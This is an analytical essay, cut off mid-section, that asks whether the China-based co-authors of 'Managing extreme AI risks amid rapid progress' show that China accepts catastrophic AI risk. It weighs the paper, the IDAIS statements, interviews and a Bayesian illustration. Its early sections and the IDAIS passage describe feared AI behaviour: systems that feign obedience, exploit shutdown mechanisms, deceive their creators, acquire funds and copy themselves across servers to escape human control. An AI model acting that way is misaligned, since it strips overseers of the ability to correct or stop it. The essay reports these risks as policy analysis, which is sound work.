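# The Chinese co-authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" as evidence that China accepts catastrophic AI risk

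## The paper and its four authors based in China

On 24 October 2023, about a week before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 24 researchers released a short policy paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems, and it asked companies and governments to do far more to prevent this, through both funding and law. Seven months later, the journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which kept the argument and added a twenty-fifth author.

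Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the paper's first two authors, share a Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) for their work on neural networks. Four of their co-authors hold posts at Chinese universities: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi. Writers on AI policy often cite these four names as evidence that China accepts the risk of an AI catastrophe. The strength of that evidence depends first on which claims the four put their names to.

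### The argument

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins its case with the speed of AI development. Bengio and colleagues observe that in 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, but four years later such systems could write software and advise on intellectual topics. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. Tech companies had the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and programmers were already using AI to build better AI. They conclude only that people should take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems will outperform humans in many critical domains "within this decade or the next".

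The danger the authors describe depends on autonomy as well as capability. Companies are building autonomous systems, which plan, act in the world and pursue goals, but the authors say nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue complex human values. A malicious developer could give a system harmful goals on purpose, and a well-meaning one could do so by accident, most likely when it skimps on testing and oversight to keep up with competitors.

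A system with the wrong goals might then be hard to stop, because money, influence and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. The authors describe AI systems that win people's trust, acquire funds, sway decision-makers and copy themselves across servers to escape human intervention. They also describe how people could lose control without any scheming by AI. If AI works faster and more cheaply than people, companies, governments and militaries may feel forced to hand it more decisions and cut back on human checks to avoid falling behind. Either way, people lose the ability to intervene, and harms such as cybercrime and manipulation escalate. The chain they describe ends in a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

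The claim about China depends most on that phrase, so its exact strength matters. The October text says "could culminate in" and gives no probability or date. The authors dropped the word "even" in *Science*. The University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, uses stronger wording than either version, "a very real chance". The co-authors endorsed the vie​w that the outcome is possible and grave enough to act on, but they did not forecast it.

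Besides extinction, the authors list social injustice, instability, mass surveillance, automated warfare and large-scale crime as risks, and they insist that present and future harms be addressed together. Loss of control takes up most of the passage on risks, so anyone who read the text before signing on would have seen that it was more than a side remark. A scholar could still, in principle, have joined mainly out of worry about surveillance or fraud.

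### A third of the budget, and a list of rules

In their most often quoted request, Bengio and colleagues call on "major tech companies and public funders" to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budget to "ensuring safety and ethical use". They describe this amount as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, although it could leave up to two-thirds of the budget for capabilities. For comparison, the University of Oxford estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were on safety.

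"A third for safety" therefore leaves out part of the request. The research that the authors want funded includes work on systems that feign obedience or exploit weaknesses in their shutdown mechanisms, but also robustness (getting a system to behave predictably in situations unlike its training), methods for looking inside models, and, in the *Science* version, ways to reduce bias. An engineer with no fear of a machine takeover has good reasons to want most of that, so agreeing with the one-third request is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than agreeing with the passage on extinction. Some retellings instead overstate the request. The publisher of *Science*, in a media summary carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, wrote of "at least one-third of their budgets", which taken literally would be a third of everything a company spends.

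The demands on governments are more specific, and less comfortable for a company or state that wants to develop AI quickly. Regulators should make developers register their models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and monitor the use of supercomputers. They should get access to advanced systems before release to test whether a model can replicate itself, break into computers or help someone make a pathogen. Developers should be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The authors want these rules to apply to the few most powerful systems, not to academic research or small, predictable models.

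In the *Science* version they asked for more proof of safety, through outside audits and "safety cases". In a safety case, a practice from aviation and other dangerous industries, the developer has to show that a product's risk is acceptable, instead of the regulator having to show that it isn't. They also wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

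"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that for exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could evade human control, governments "must be prepared to" license development, stop it in response to worrying capabilities, and require security that can withstand state-level hackers. Until such rules exist, it says, companies should publish if-then commitments, which specify the safety measures they will take if a model has a specific dangerous ability.

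The October paper proposes that governments hold in reserve the power to stop AI development, not that they use it now. An open letter in March 2023, signed by Bengio, Russell and tens of thousands of others, went further and called on laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. A person can accept the paper's proposal and still want the fastest progress that safety allows.

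### From October 2023 to May 2024

The two versions differ in ways relevant to the four authors based in China. The October title refers to "AI risks" and the *Science* title to "extreme AI risks", the authors' term for large-scale social harm, malicious use and irreversible loss of human control. Governments had to be ready to "pause" development in the first version and to "halt" it in the second, and the University of Oxford lists deployment of such systems along with development. In both versions the measures last only until adequate protections are ready, so "halt" is less final than it sounds.

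The authors also added a passage that credits China, along with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, with taking first steps to govern frontier AI. They cite the interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued in July 2023. But they judge the efforts of all these governments far too small for the progress that may be coming.

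The new author was Trevor Darrell, a specialist in computer vision. A reader who counts the names may still get 24, because one of the organisers, JanB (2024), used the old list when announcing the revised version in *Paper in Science*.

### The four

Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the most famous of the four. He won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation, and he is still the one publicists mention, as "China's first Turing Award winner". He is third in the author list, after Bengio and Hinton.

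Ya-Qin Zhang also works at Tsinghua, where he heads an institute for research on AI in industry. The University of Oxford lists him among the paper's experts on computer vision. He was president of the Chinese search company Baidu until 2019 and has the closest ties to business of the four.

Xue Lan (listed in the paper in Western order, as Lan Xue) studies public policy at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He writes on "agile governance", the idea that regulators should adjust rules quickly as a technology changes instead of waiting to pass one comprehensive law. He also advises the Chinese government.

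Gao Qiqi (Qiqi Gao in the paper) is a political scientist at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. The University of Oxford describes him, Xue and the Canadian scholar Gillian Hadfield as leading legal scholars and social scientists of AI. He is easy to miss in short accounts of the paper. Oxford named only Yao in the main text of its release and put Gao and the other two in the notes for editors, while TIME named none of the four when it reported on the October version.

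Dawn Song, who follows Yao in the list, is not one of the four, as she works at the University of California, Berkeley. The authors include no serving Chinese official and no head of a Chinese AI company. A co-author who introduced the October text of Bengio and colleagues on an online forum claimed "no participation from industry". That is true of the big AI laboratories as institutions, but one author, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, is chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The *Science* paper discloses interests for several authors but none for the four in China.

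### What a co-author answers for

TIME at first called the October document an open letter, then corrected itself on the day of release: "It is a paper, not an open letter." The corrected article still calls Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, "a co-author of the letter". The distinction matters because an author, by scholarly convention, had a hand in the work, while someone who signs an open letter usually agrees to a text that others have finished. That text is sometimes a single sentence, as with the statement on extinction risk that more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed in May 2023.

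Journals differ on how much a person must contribute to be listed as an author. In *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*, McNutt, Bradford and colleagues (2018), who included an editor from the *Science* journals, proposed a common standard. Each author should contribute substantially, approve the submitted version and any later version that substantially changes their own part, answer for that part, and make sure that questions about the rest are resolved. This was a recommendation to journals, not a rule of *Science*. In *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed journals in May 2025 and found that only some had adopted the standard. They also think it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for the whole of a paper that spans several disciplines.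 By that reasoning, Xue and Gao need not vouch for the technical claim that nobody can yet align an AI system, and Yao need not defend the details of licensing.

A sceptic might suspect that the organisers wanted famous names from China more than they wanted help with drafting. McNutt and colleagues call this guest authorship, which means crediting people for their standing when they contributed nothing of substance. There is slight evidence against it in Xue's case. The references in *Science* include two of his articles on agile governance that are missing from the October list, and the paper's call for institutions that can act fast and avoid inflexible laws is close to his own theme. The references include nothing by Yao, Zhang or Gao, but that proves little either way. The suspicion matters less for judging what China-based scholars accept than it would in a dispute over credit, because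 a guest author who read and approved the text has still endorsed it.

The authors used the word "consensus" for the October version, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), presented it as a consensus paper by leading scientists and governance experts from the US, China, the EU, the UK and elsewhere. That consensus is only among the people on the author list. The summary for the *Science* version states that researchers in general have reached no consensus on how to manage extreme risks. People who agree on a joint text can also have very different outlooks. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who had declined to sign the earlier open letters, told TIME that he joined this paper because its cautiously optimistic tone suited him better. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another author, remarked for the Oxford release that evolution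 seems to be switching to "extinction of the smartest". The release quotes eight of the authors but none of the four from China, so it doesn't show whether their outlooks are closer to Abbeel's or Harari's.

The four co-authors based in China may not have approved every word of the final paper. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, another co-author, died in March 2024, before *Science* published it, and a reader of the online announcement asked whether he could have consented to its contents. The organisers' side answered that Kahneman had approved the manuscript after peer review and before the journal's editorial comments, and so had approved everything of substance. One reply in the comment thread added, with the caution "if I remember right", that the other authors had no further round of approval for the final edits either. If this recollection is correct, the four in China approved the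 paper's substance, but it is unclear whether "halt" replaced "pause" before or after they gave their approval. That one word matters little, because the October 2023 text, which also listed them as authors, already included loss of control, extinction, licensing and the power to stop development.

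## How the authorship is cited as Chinese acceptance

People began using the author list as an argument about China as soon as the paper came out. On the online forum LessWrong, a co-author listed what they liked about the paper. The first item was that top academic researchers "from both the West and China" had written it together. One reader welcomed this as an answer to people in the West who respond to calls to slow AI down with "but China will get there first!" The reader argued that there is no arms race unless people decide there is one.

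The same reader did not think that China had accepted the risk. They had the impression that it was little discussed there, and hoped that the Chinese co-authors would prompt the government to ask its own researchers about it. Later writers have mostly treated the co-authors as evidence that China already accepts the risk.

Western publicity paid little attention to the four Chinese co-authors. The University of Oxford quoted none of them, and TIME mentioned China only as a regulator that was ahead of the West because its rules for chatbots were already in force. Tsinghua, where three of the four work, gave the paper more attention. A week after it appeared in *Science*, Tsinghua University (2024) posted a Chinese translation of the full text on the website of its public policy school, under a headline about Xue's part in a "heavyweight" article. Chinese readers could therefore find the warning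 about extinction, and the names of Yao, Zhang and Xue, on the site of one of the country's leading state universities.

### Writers who cite the paper

The fullest early account is in *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter published in the autumn of 2023 by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety. Concordia named all four Chinese co-authors and added that Xue and Gao sit on an expert committee on AI governance under the Ministry of Science and Technology. It concluded that the paper and a separate dialogue between scientists showed "agreement on frontier AI risks", meaning agreement among prominent scientists. Concordia put the paper under expert views and reported the Chinese government's own moves that autumn under other headings.

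Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, made the most careful case that the concern had spread further. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) wrote of "mounting evidence that China does indeed share these concerns". His evidence includes "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", along with technical research, public talks and government documents. He names Yao and Xue as authors and quotes the sentence on extinction. But when he describes the one-third request, he mentions only tech companies and safety research, leaving out public funders and "ethical use".

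Sheehan also explains why professors' views might matter to the state. Academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and often have more influence on policy than their American counterparts. As many of the country's elite scientists warned of the danger, he writes, the Communist Party and the government began to issue clearer statements about it. This is plausible, but the paper can't have prompted the earliest of the statements he describes, because President Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, six days before the paper came out. If scientists influenced the initiative, they did so through earlier talks or private advice.

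Sheehan's opening line refers to "China", but he distinguishes the scientists from the Party leadership. He doesn't treat even China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the 2023 summit, as proof that the leaders were worried. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had long feared that other countries would exclude them from international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign whatever they thought of the risk.

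Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, similarly distinguish the experts' views from the government's. They cite the *Science* version in a profile of Xue, as one sign that he has been outspoken abroad about the risks of advanced AI, and mention that Yao is also an author. Their subject is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. They think the experts behind it "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophe, but that the government probably backs it mainly to have a part in global discussions. They also see hints that the group is influencing the leadership.

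### Writers who cite only the authors, or neither

In the same month as Sheehan's article, The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) described a dispute between Chinese officials who want faster progress and "a clique of elite scientists with the Communist Party's ear". The clique includes three of the paper's authors, Yao, Zhang and Xue. The Economist names them for their opinions and positions, such as Yao's July remark that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, without identifying them as co-authors. The article claims that the scientists have influence as well as beliefs about AI risk, but the dispute means they had not yet won.

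The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, compiled a memo of encouraging statements for people who doubt that China would cooperate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) starts with Xi, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and Premier Li Qiang, followed by Yao and Xue as leaders of CnAISDA. It does not cite "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". MIRI states that Yao and Xue have both expressed concern about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI", and for Yao it quotes a warning from June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. For Xue it quotes only a remark, from a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026, that international agreements on AI are fragmented, which supports MIRI's claim about him less well than the paper would have.

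The Chinese speakers at that panel were also asked whether Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of "existential risks", according to the transcript in Pekingnology.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the loosest wording. He put "China cares about the same safety risks as us" in the headline of his newsletter *Import AI 422* (Clark, 2025). He cites neither the paper nor any of its authors. His evidence is a report of about 100 pages in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested some 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Clark found that these risks overlap almost completely with the ones American companies report on. In the body of the newsletter he claims only "some agreement across Chinese and Western researchers about what to study", which the report supports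 well. The headline extends this from one laboratory to the whole country. The China Media Project, which quotes both Clark's headline and Sheehan's argument, calls this kind of reading "imagined convergence".

### The Ditchley Park statement

A separate statement from the same weeks is easy to confuse with the paper. At the beginning of November 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese academics attending the Bletchley summit had signed a statement calling AI an "existential risk to humanity". The signatories, Yao among them, wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety. The statement came from an October 2023 meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) between Chinese and Western scientists. MR Online used the story to argue against limiting China's role at the summit, since some Chinese delegates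 had endorsed a stronger warning than the governments' own declaration.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a partner in the meeting, published the text in English and Chinese a week after the paper came out. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories ask leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The Financial Times therefore rounded the third down. The request is close to the paper's, but the paper's third can also be spent on "ethical use".

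The Ditchley statement gives a blunter warning than the paper. Its signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the October text of the paper does not use the term "existential risk" and gives no date for a catastrophe. The Chinese version of the statement is stronger still, using *jiang* (将), "will", where the English has "may". It still describes a risk, not a certain catastrophe, but the organisers did not soften the statement for Chinese readers.

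Four people from Chinese institutions signed at Ditchley, the same number as among the paper's authors, which makes the two documents easier still to mix up. Only Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are on both lists. The others at Ditchley were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Xue and Gao did not sign, so a writer who credits the paper's Chinese authors with the Ditchley statement is right about two of them and wrong about the other two. (Xue has since signed two other IDAIS statements, by Singer and colleagues' count.)

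The Ditchley meeting is better evidence than the paper that Yao and Zhang accept catastrophic AI risk. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they convened the meeting with Bengio and Russell to help prevent the worst outcomes of AI, including human extinction. A famous scholar might lend his name to someone else's paper as a favour, but he is less likely to help call an international meeting about a danger he doesn't believe in.

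### Four claims about China

When people say that China accepts the risk of an AI catastrophe, they could mean any of these claims, which are progressively harder to support with an author list:

1. Some senior Chinese scholars accept the risk.
2. Chinese experts in general accept it.
3. The Chinese government says that it accepts it.
4. The Chinese government acts on it, even at some cost to its other aims.

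A government can ignore a danger that its country's experts agree on, or sign declarations that few of them believe.

The paper is direct evidence of the views of the four senior Chinese scholars who signed it. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese experts in general, because an author list doesn't show who would have declined an invitation. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) has the same limitation on a larger scale. Wasil and Durgin searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and collected statements by scholars and officials that acknowledged extreme dangers. Such a search finds worried people whether they are common or rare, and Wasil and Durgin say that they did not set out to describe the debate over how likely the dangers are. They describe the Chinese scholars who voice existential concern as an "influential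 minority", but their abstract refers only to "experts in both countries", which a hurried reader could take to mean experts in general.

The author list adds almost nothing to what the Chinese government says about AI risk, since anyone can read its statements. Evidence of whether it acts would come from laws, budgets and what Chinese companies have to do before they release a model. The LessWrong reader's argument depends on action, because someone who objects that "China will get there first" is predicting how Chinese companies and the Chinese state will behave. That person could agree that Yao is sincerely worried without changing the prediction. The four names are enough to rebut a weaker objection, that fear of losing control of AI is a Western preoccupation that serious Chinese scientists don't share.

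### The same evidence with numbers

A calculation shows how one fact can be strong evidence for the first of these claims but weak evidence about the country's leaders. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that a reader starts out undecided, at 50%, on whether some senior Chinese scholars accept the risk. If some do, there might be a 50% chance of finding such scholars among the authors of a paper like this one, since the organisers might not have asked them, or they might have declined. If none do, the chance might be 2%, because scholars seldom put their names to a warning about extinction that they reject. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

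(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.25 / 0.26 ≈ 96%

Now take the claim that China's leadership shares the concern, and start at 30%. If the leaders are worried, scholars can safely join such a paper, so the chance of seeing them on it might be 90%. But if the leaders are not worried, the chance might still be 60%. The scholars can hold the view on their own account, and a government that wants a place in international discussions has little reason to stop them. The result is:

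(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

The authorship would be 90% likely if China's leaders were worried about the risk, but it hardly changes the estimate of whether they are, because it would be almost as likely if they weren't. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods. The authorship is 25 times as likely if some Chinese scholars accept the risk as if none do, but only 1.5 times as likely if the leaders share the concern as if they don't. The scholars' estimate would still end at about 91% if it started at 30%, as the leaders' does, so the different starting points don't explain the different results.

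A critic who suspects that Chinese scholars joined for prestige, or out of worry about surveillance and fraud, might raise the 2% to 10%, which would lower the first result to 83%. The 60% is more open to argument. If professors at state universities needed political approval to sign a text like this, their signatures would reveal more about the leadership's views. Lowering the 60% to 30% would raise the second result to 56%. But the dispute that The Economist describes is a reason to keep the figure high. In 2024 the minister of science and technology wrote that development was China's greatest source of security, while Yao was publicly warning about the end of humanity. If a scholar can disagree that openly with a minister, his name on a paper is weak evidence of the minister's views.

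The items on a list like MIRI's or Sheehan's are not all independent, so a reader also can't repeat the calculation for each new one. Yao co-wrote the paper, convened the Ditchley meeting and helps to lead CnAISDA. Together, these make it very hard to doubt that Yao is worried, but they are still evidence about only one man.

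## Whether the authors and other Chinese experts hold the view

A joint paper shows what each author was willing to sign, but someone else may have chosen the wording. The authors' own speeches and interviews are better evidence of what they believe, especially those they gave in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

### Yao and Zhang

Yao's view is the easiest to establish. In June 2025 he warned that AI models would deceive people and called for attention to "existential risks", according to a South China Morning Post report that MIRI cites. He has held this view publicly for years, and it closely matches the paper's warning about systems that feign obedience.

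Yao doesn't always put it so starkly. In other 2025 remarks, reported in Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said "several experts" had argued that people may struggle to control an AI smarter than they are. He added that people everywhere could live better if governments handled safety well, and recommended Shanghai as a world centre for the work. Yao heads a research institute in Shanghai that helped to host an IDAIS meeting there, so he has something to gain from the city's reputation in AI safety. But he had helped to found the dialogues in England two years earlier.

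Zhang's view is harder to determine. Speaking for himself, he has repeatedly called for at least 10% of AI budgets to go to research on risks, well below the third proposed in the paper he co-authored. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the paper's third also covers ethical use and general reliability, and Zhang's 10% is a minimum. Still, the paper is not reliable evidence of how much he thinks should be spent.

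There is no such gap on the size of the danger. Zhang signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At Ditchley Park that October, he and Yao signed a statement, published by CHAI, that described "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

### Xue in the Party's newspaper

At the end of July 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published an interview with Xue, which Pekingnology (2026) translated into English. Xue divided the risks of AI into three kinds: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society. He called loss of control the most concerning and said both it and misuse had already begun to emerge.

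Later in the interview, Xue raised the idea of a pause himself, saying that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly but described how AI might start to improve itself in a continuous cycle, without human engineers, until nobody could know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. He thinks people must keep ultimate control of AI systems.

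This is close to the paper's argument, and Xue made it in Chinese to the readers of a Party newspaper. He took little political risk, because two weeks earlier Xi Jinping had called for measures to prevent loss of control, in a speech that MIRI quotes. Xue had already put his name to the same worry in October 2023, which makes it less likely that he was only repeating Xi's line in the interview.

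Other parts of the interview are much more optimistic. Xue said that China has one of the most positive attitudes to AI of any country. He attributed Western anxiety to the painful adjustments that Europe and the United States went through during the earlier industrial revolutions, whereas China received those technologies when they were already mature. He also claimed that China guides AI's development more actively than any other country and quickly introduces laws when a problem emerges.

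Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, barely touched on catastrophe in a speech to a digital economy conference at Tsinghua. The university published the speech in Chinese on 30 July. Xue criticised the belief that better models will bring social progress by themselves, and the forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) within two or three years will make trillions of dollars of growth inevitable. His main comparison was with the car, which changed society only once there were roads, petrol stations, insurance and driving licences. He argued that AI needs similar support, and that building this support is "the central task" of the next stage. He counted the Chinese public's optimism as an advantage.

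Human extinction would be an unusual topic for a conference on the digital economy, and the support Xue has in mind includes auditing, certification and liability rules. Even so, someone who thought a catastrophe was close would probably not choose the spread of AI through the economy as the central task. Xue seems to believe both that loss of control is the worst of the risks and that China should adopt AI quickly. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" does not argue against holding both views, since it calls for strict rules only for the most powerful systems.

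### The panel on Capitol Hill

Xue had his most prominent foreign audience on 29 April 2026, when Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, convened a discussion on the "existential threat" of AI. Xue and Zeng Yi, who had signed the Ditchley statement, joined by video from China. The physicist Max Tegmark of MIT and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal also spoke. The event lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

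Sanders opened by asking the panel whether AI posed a substantial threat to the human race, and whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or Yao when he spoke of existential risks. Tegmark thought that Hinton and Yao were understating the danger, Zeng agreed that it was real, and Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acted. When Sanders reached Xue, he asked instead whether the international community had come together effectively to deal with AI, so Xue did not have to say whether Yao, his co-author on the paper, was exaggerating. The full transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

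Xue answered that countries had been trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He called their efforts fragmented, listing the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, the new United Nations bodies, and regional and bilateral projects. He gave three reasons. The risks are very uncertain, so people may not see them coming. Technology changes faster than governance, which scholars call the pacing problem. And geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together.

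Sanders then asked what China was doing to regulate the risks. Xue said that China was trying to balance innovation and safety. Under agile governance, he said, regulators should accept that rules made quickly will have gaps, which they can fill later. Officials and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together, and governments should avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He said that China had started with general principles, then passed laws on data and cybersecurity, and then added specific rules for new products such as chatbots, while companies made voluntary safety commitments. He admitted that the system still had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

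In *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview recorded in Dalian that June, Xue explained to Kaiser Kuo why he accepts the gaps in regulation. Regulators usually review all the evidence, consult experts and stakeholders, and aim for a complete and accurate rule. By the time they finish, Xue said, the AI they meant to regulate has already changed.

This fits the paper's call for quick, flexible regulators better than its call for them to demand safety cases and be ready to license or stop the development of exceptionally capable systems. A regulator who works with companies as partners and seldom punishes them could take those steps only if loss of control counts as a clear danger to the public interest. Xue did not say on the panel whether it does.

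Xue argued that the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" that the US and China are in an AI race. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) centred its coverage of him on this remark. He sees the real competition as a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. He acknowledged the geopolitical rivalry but proposed "safe zones" where both sides could work on standards and technology for AI safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

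Xue's institute gave a more alarming account of the evening than his answers alone support. In Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the institute reported that all four experts considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome and warned that current assessments may underestimate the risk. In the transcript, only Tegmark and Krueger say that people underestimate it. But Xue directs the institute, and it is unlikely to have attributed these views to him against his wishes.

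The American reaction was hostile even before the event. In a post quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for asking foreigners to advise Americans on AI regulation. He argued that AI would become dangerous if any country but the United States set the rules for the world. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

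The Washington Post followed with an editorial titled "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". It noted that Xue and Zeng had called for the United Nations to help create guardrails, although Xue had also said that the UN's existing efforts were among those falling short. Fox News described the two as Chinese AI governance officials. Both sit on a government advisory committee, but they spoke as scholars.

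Bessent's objection is about who writes the rules, so it would apply even if Xue were completely sincere, and evidence that Chinese scientists fear an AI catastrophe can't rebut it.

### What the four have signed since

Statements from the later IDAIS meetings were stronger than the paper on some points. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their creators. In Shanghai in July 2025, they stated that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for verifiable international red lines.

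| IDAIS statement | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Gao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | signed | signed | no | no |
| Beijing, March 2024 | signed | signed | signed | no |
| Venice, September 2024 | signed | signed | signed | no |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| London, April 2026 | signed | signed | not named | not named |

The names for the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, except Zhang's for Venice, which that list omits but FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang among the signatories and mentions neither Xue nor Gao.

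All four of the paper's China-based authors signed the Shanghai statement. This matters most for Gao, who had moved to Fudan University in Shanghai by then. He signed two warnings almost two years apart, for different organisers, which makes it less likely that he joined the paper as a favour. The two signatures are weak evidence of how probable he thinks a catastrophe is.

Xue may have gone further by backing an October 2025 public statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. On the Sanders panel, Zeng described the statement as one that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed, and Xue, who was on the call, did not correct him. If Zeng was right, Xue has endorsed a ban that would apply now, whereas in 2023 he and his co-authors asked only that governments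 be ready to stop development.

### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

A critic can object that nearly all of this is meant for foreign audiences. A British or American organiser drafts a statement, Chinese scholars sign it, and China gains a reputation for responsibility without giving anything up. A more suspicious critic might add that Chinese scholars have a reason to encourage American fears, because the United States might then slow down and let China catch up.

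The scholars also try to frighten Chinese readers, which they would have no reason to do if that were the purpose. Xue's interview is one example. Another is the Chinese translation of the *Science* paper, which Xue's institute supplied to Tsinghua's website, where it appears beside the English text. The translators did not soften the warning that the unchecked advance of AI may end in large losses of life and "人类被边缘化或灭绝" (the marginalization or extinction of humanity). They also kept the one-third request and the warning that governments and militaries may hand important roles to AI.

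The Chinese translation is less faithful on the remedies. The English text calls for governments to be prepared to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, which the Chinese translates as *guanli* (管理), "manage". "Halt" became *zanting* (暂停), "suspend", which is closer to the "pause" of the October 2023 version. The Chinese omits the English text's call for regulators to require whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

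Political caution could explain these changes, but so could haste. The translators also shortened politically harmless parts of the governance section, and they kept a mention of "pervasive surveillance" that a politically cautious editor might have cut first. In either case, a Chinese reader of the translation would learn how severe the authors think the risks could be, but would see a milder version of what they want governments to do about them.

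Zhang's institute did something similar in May 2026, when it published the full London statement in Chinese and English as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua University, 2026). Most of the statement is about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control appears near the end as one of the future risks. The Chinese version is more alarming in places. The English says that some damage from cyberattacks "is now likely", while the Chinese says that it is now hard to avoid. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The different figures look like a translation error, but nobody toned the text down for Chinese readers.

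These examples refute the claim that the scholars warn only foreigners. They are weaker evidence against the milder objection that the scholars stress catastrophe more abroad than at home. Xue's speech on the digital economy supports that objection, and a translation on a university website reaches far fewer people than a famous professor's speech about growth. The People's Daily interview is the best evidence against the milder objection.

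### Other Chinese experts

The four authors, whom the paper's organisers chose, could all be sincere and still be unusual.

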